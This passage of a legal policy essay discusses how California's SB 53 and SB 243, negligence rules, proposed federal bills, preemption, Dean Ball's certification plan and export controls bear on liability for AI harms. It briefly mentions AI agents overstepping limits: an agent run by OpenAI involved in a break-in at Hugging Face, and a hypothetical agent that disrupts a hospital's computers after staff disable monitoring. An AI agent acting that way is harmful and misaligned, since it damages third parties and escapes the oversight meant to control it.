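For catastrophic risk, legislation came first. SB 53 took effect 359 days after it was introduced, and almost 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. No court appears to have ordered a frontier developer to pay damages for exposing the public to such a risk. If Hugging Face had sued on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, the median federal timetable would have put the trial in about May 2029, more than a year after Illinois's audits begin.

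SB 53 is ahead in imposing legal duties, but there is little sign yet that these duties have changed how developers handle their strongest models. OpenAI introduced new monitoring rules weeks after the break-in, and those rules went beyond anything SB 53 specifies.

### How a statute can strengthen a lawsuit

A plaintiff can use a statute in court even if only the attorney general can collect its fines. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if:

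1. the defendant violated a statute
2. the violation caused the injury
3. the injury was of the kind the statute was meant to prevent
4. the victim was one of the people it was meant to protect.

SB 243 fits this rule well. If an operator had no procedure for conversations about suicide and a teenager died after such a conversation, the family would still have to prove causation but could easily meet the other conditions. The operator could try to rebut the presumption by showing that it acted reasonably.

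SB 53 fits less well. Suppose a developer's framework promises to monitor agents constantly during tests, its staff turn the monitoring off, and an agent disrupts a hospital's computers and causes a patient's death. The developer has violated its framework and therefore the statute. But it could argue that SB 53 is meant to prevent disasters with more than 50 victims, so one death is not the kind of injury the law addresses.

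The patient's family could still use the framework as ordinary evidence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider a police department's own safety rules when deciding whether an officer had driven carelessly, although the rules weren't conclusive. A published framework similarly shows that the developer knew about a danger and considered a precaution practical. Even the state's reporting page, run by Cal OES, calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

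Frameworks also make it easy to compare a developer's precautions with its competitors'. But a developer can still be negligent for omitting a precaution that nobody else takes. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided with working radios. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Judge Hand held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

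The drawback is that a specific promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. A developer that promises 200 hours of outside testing violates its framework if it does only 150, while one that promises "appropriate" testing may comply with only ten. SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to each topic but sets no minimum. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would license outside organisations to verify compliance.

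### Statutes that create a right to sue

SB 243 also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The $1,000 minimum matters more for small, widespread harms than for a family with a $10 million claim. If 100,000 users could each show that one violation injured them, they could claim $100 million in total.

SB 53 gives the public no such right, but it protects employees who report serious dangers and lets those who win a retaliation case recover their legal fees. With these protections, employees could report failures that no outside victim would discover.

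The proposed AI LEAD Act would create a much broader right to sue. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53 and less than two weeks after Garcia and Matthew Raine testified in the Senate. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. State and federal officials could sue too, and developers could not use contract terms to escape liability.

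The bill would settle whether AI software counts as a product, which Garcia's case left open, and would remove one of the barriers that have protected software makers. Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. The bill would do little about an unreleased model that damages only a stranger's computer system, unless courts read its definition of harm and its coverage of developers broadly. Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December 2026, more than 14 months after it was introduced.

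### How Congress could cut lawsuits off

Congress could also stop both kinds of pressure through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, so the federal government would have to persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

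A federal AI preemption bill's effect on lawsuits would depend on its wording. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel* that a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked tort claims, because a damages award in effect requires a company to change its product. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it let a man sue a boat engine's maker over his wife's death, although Congress had preempted any state "law or regulation" on boat safety. The boating statute also expressly preserved some tort claims. An AI bill worded like the medical device statute could end suits like the Raines', while one worded like the boating statute might displace SB 53 but allow those suits.

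Replacing state rules with equivalent federal ones would be less drastic than preemption without a federal substitute, which would remove the duties altogether. For incident reporting, SB 53 already allows such a replacement by authorising California's Office of Emergency Services to designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent, so that a developer can report once.

### Ball's trade: certification for protection from suits

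Dean Ball, who objects to broad liability, wants legislators to adopt the plan in Ball (2025), *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, under which a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, submit to annual audits and receive a certificate. In return, victims could not sue the developer in tort for harm caused by users' misuse of its models. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose this protection.

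The plan would affect the cases in this field very differently:

| Case | Would a certificate have protected OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| Shootings at Florida State and Tumbler Ridge | Yes, unless it was at least grossly negligent |
| Adam Raine's suicide | Unclear, because the user harmed himself |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No, because OpenAI was running the agents itself |
| States' consumer-protection suits | No, because the plan covers only tort claims |

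Ball compares AI with electricity and telephones. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company, he argues, because a technology with so many uses can be misused in too many ways for its supplier to be held responsible. He also fears that a single bad ruling by a judge or jury without expertise could set back American AI development by months. The comparison is reasonable when AI writes a spreadsheet formula or translates a text, but it is weaker when a chatbot answers a gunman's questions, because a phone company doesn't compose the conversation or normally review it.

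Ball would discourage lax certifiers by letting the commission revoke their licences. Every developer that a certifier had certified would then lose its protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid careless certifiers. But officials might hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that had certified most of the industry, because most developers would lose protection at once.

Ball's plan would partly replace the tort system, but the trade it offers would work only if developers feared lawsuits. A developer that expected to pay $50 million a year for misuse would join if certification cost $30 million. It would stay out if victims won so rarely that it expected to pay only $10 million.

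Ball's plan includes no compensation fund, so a victim of misuse covered by its liability shield would usually receive nothing from the developer. By contrast, he notes that victims receive an estimated 85% of the money in the vaccine injury programme, a much larger share than in tort cases. Victims under his plan would also lose discovery unless they could allege gross negligence, and Delta's case against CrowdStrike suggests that disputes over that exception could last for years. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI according to *Trust but Verify*, also suggests a milder version in which certification would create a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could rebut. This seems a better balance because it would reward audited precautions without leaving a careless developer immune.

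### The fast executive route

The federal government has moved faster than any legislature or court. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on July 1. OpenAI took longer than that to launch parental controls after the Raines sued. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual requirement for public comment and from most court review, so officials can act quickly.

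This happened quickly, without settled rules. A June executive order called for a voluntary system in which the government would see the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI nevertheless limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

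The withdrawal kept two Anthropic models off the market for less than three weeks. Without a published standard, other developers can't tell which tests or safeguards would have kept those models available, so the withdrawal gave them little guidance on how to make their own safer. A court ruling at least gives reasons, and a statute lets companies prepare before it takes effect.

State officials have used a company's need for approval as leverage more slowly and with clearer results. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its corporate restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an 18-month investigation that ended with concessions, including a commitment to prioritise safety. The attorneys general didn't need an injured plaintiff or a new AI statute, but they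 had this power only because OpenAI wanted to restructure and a nonprofit controlled it.
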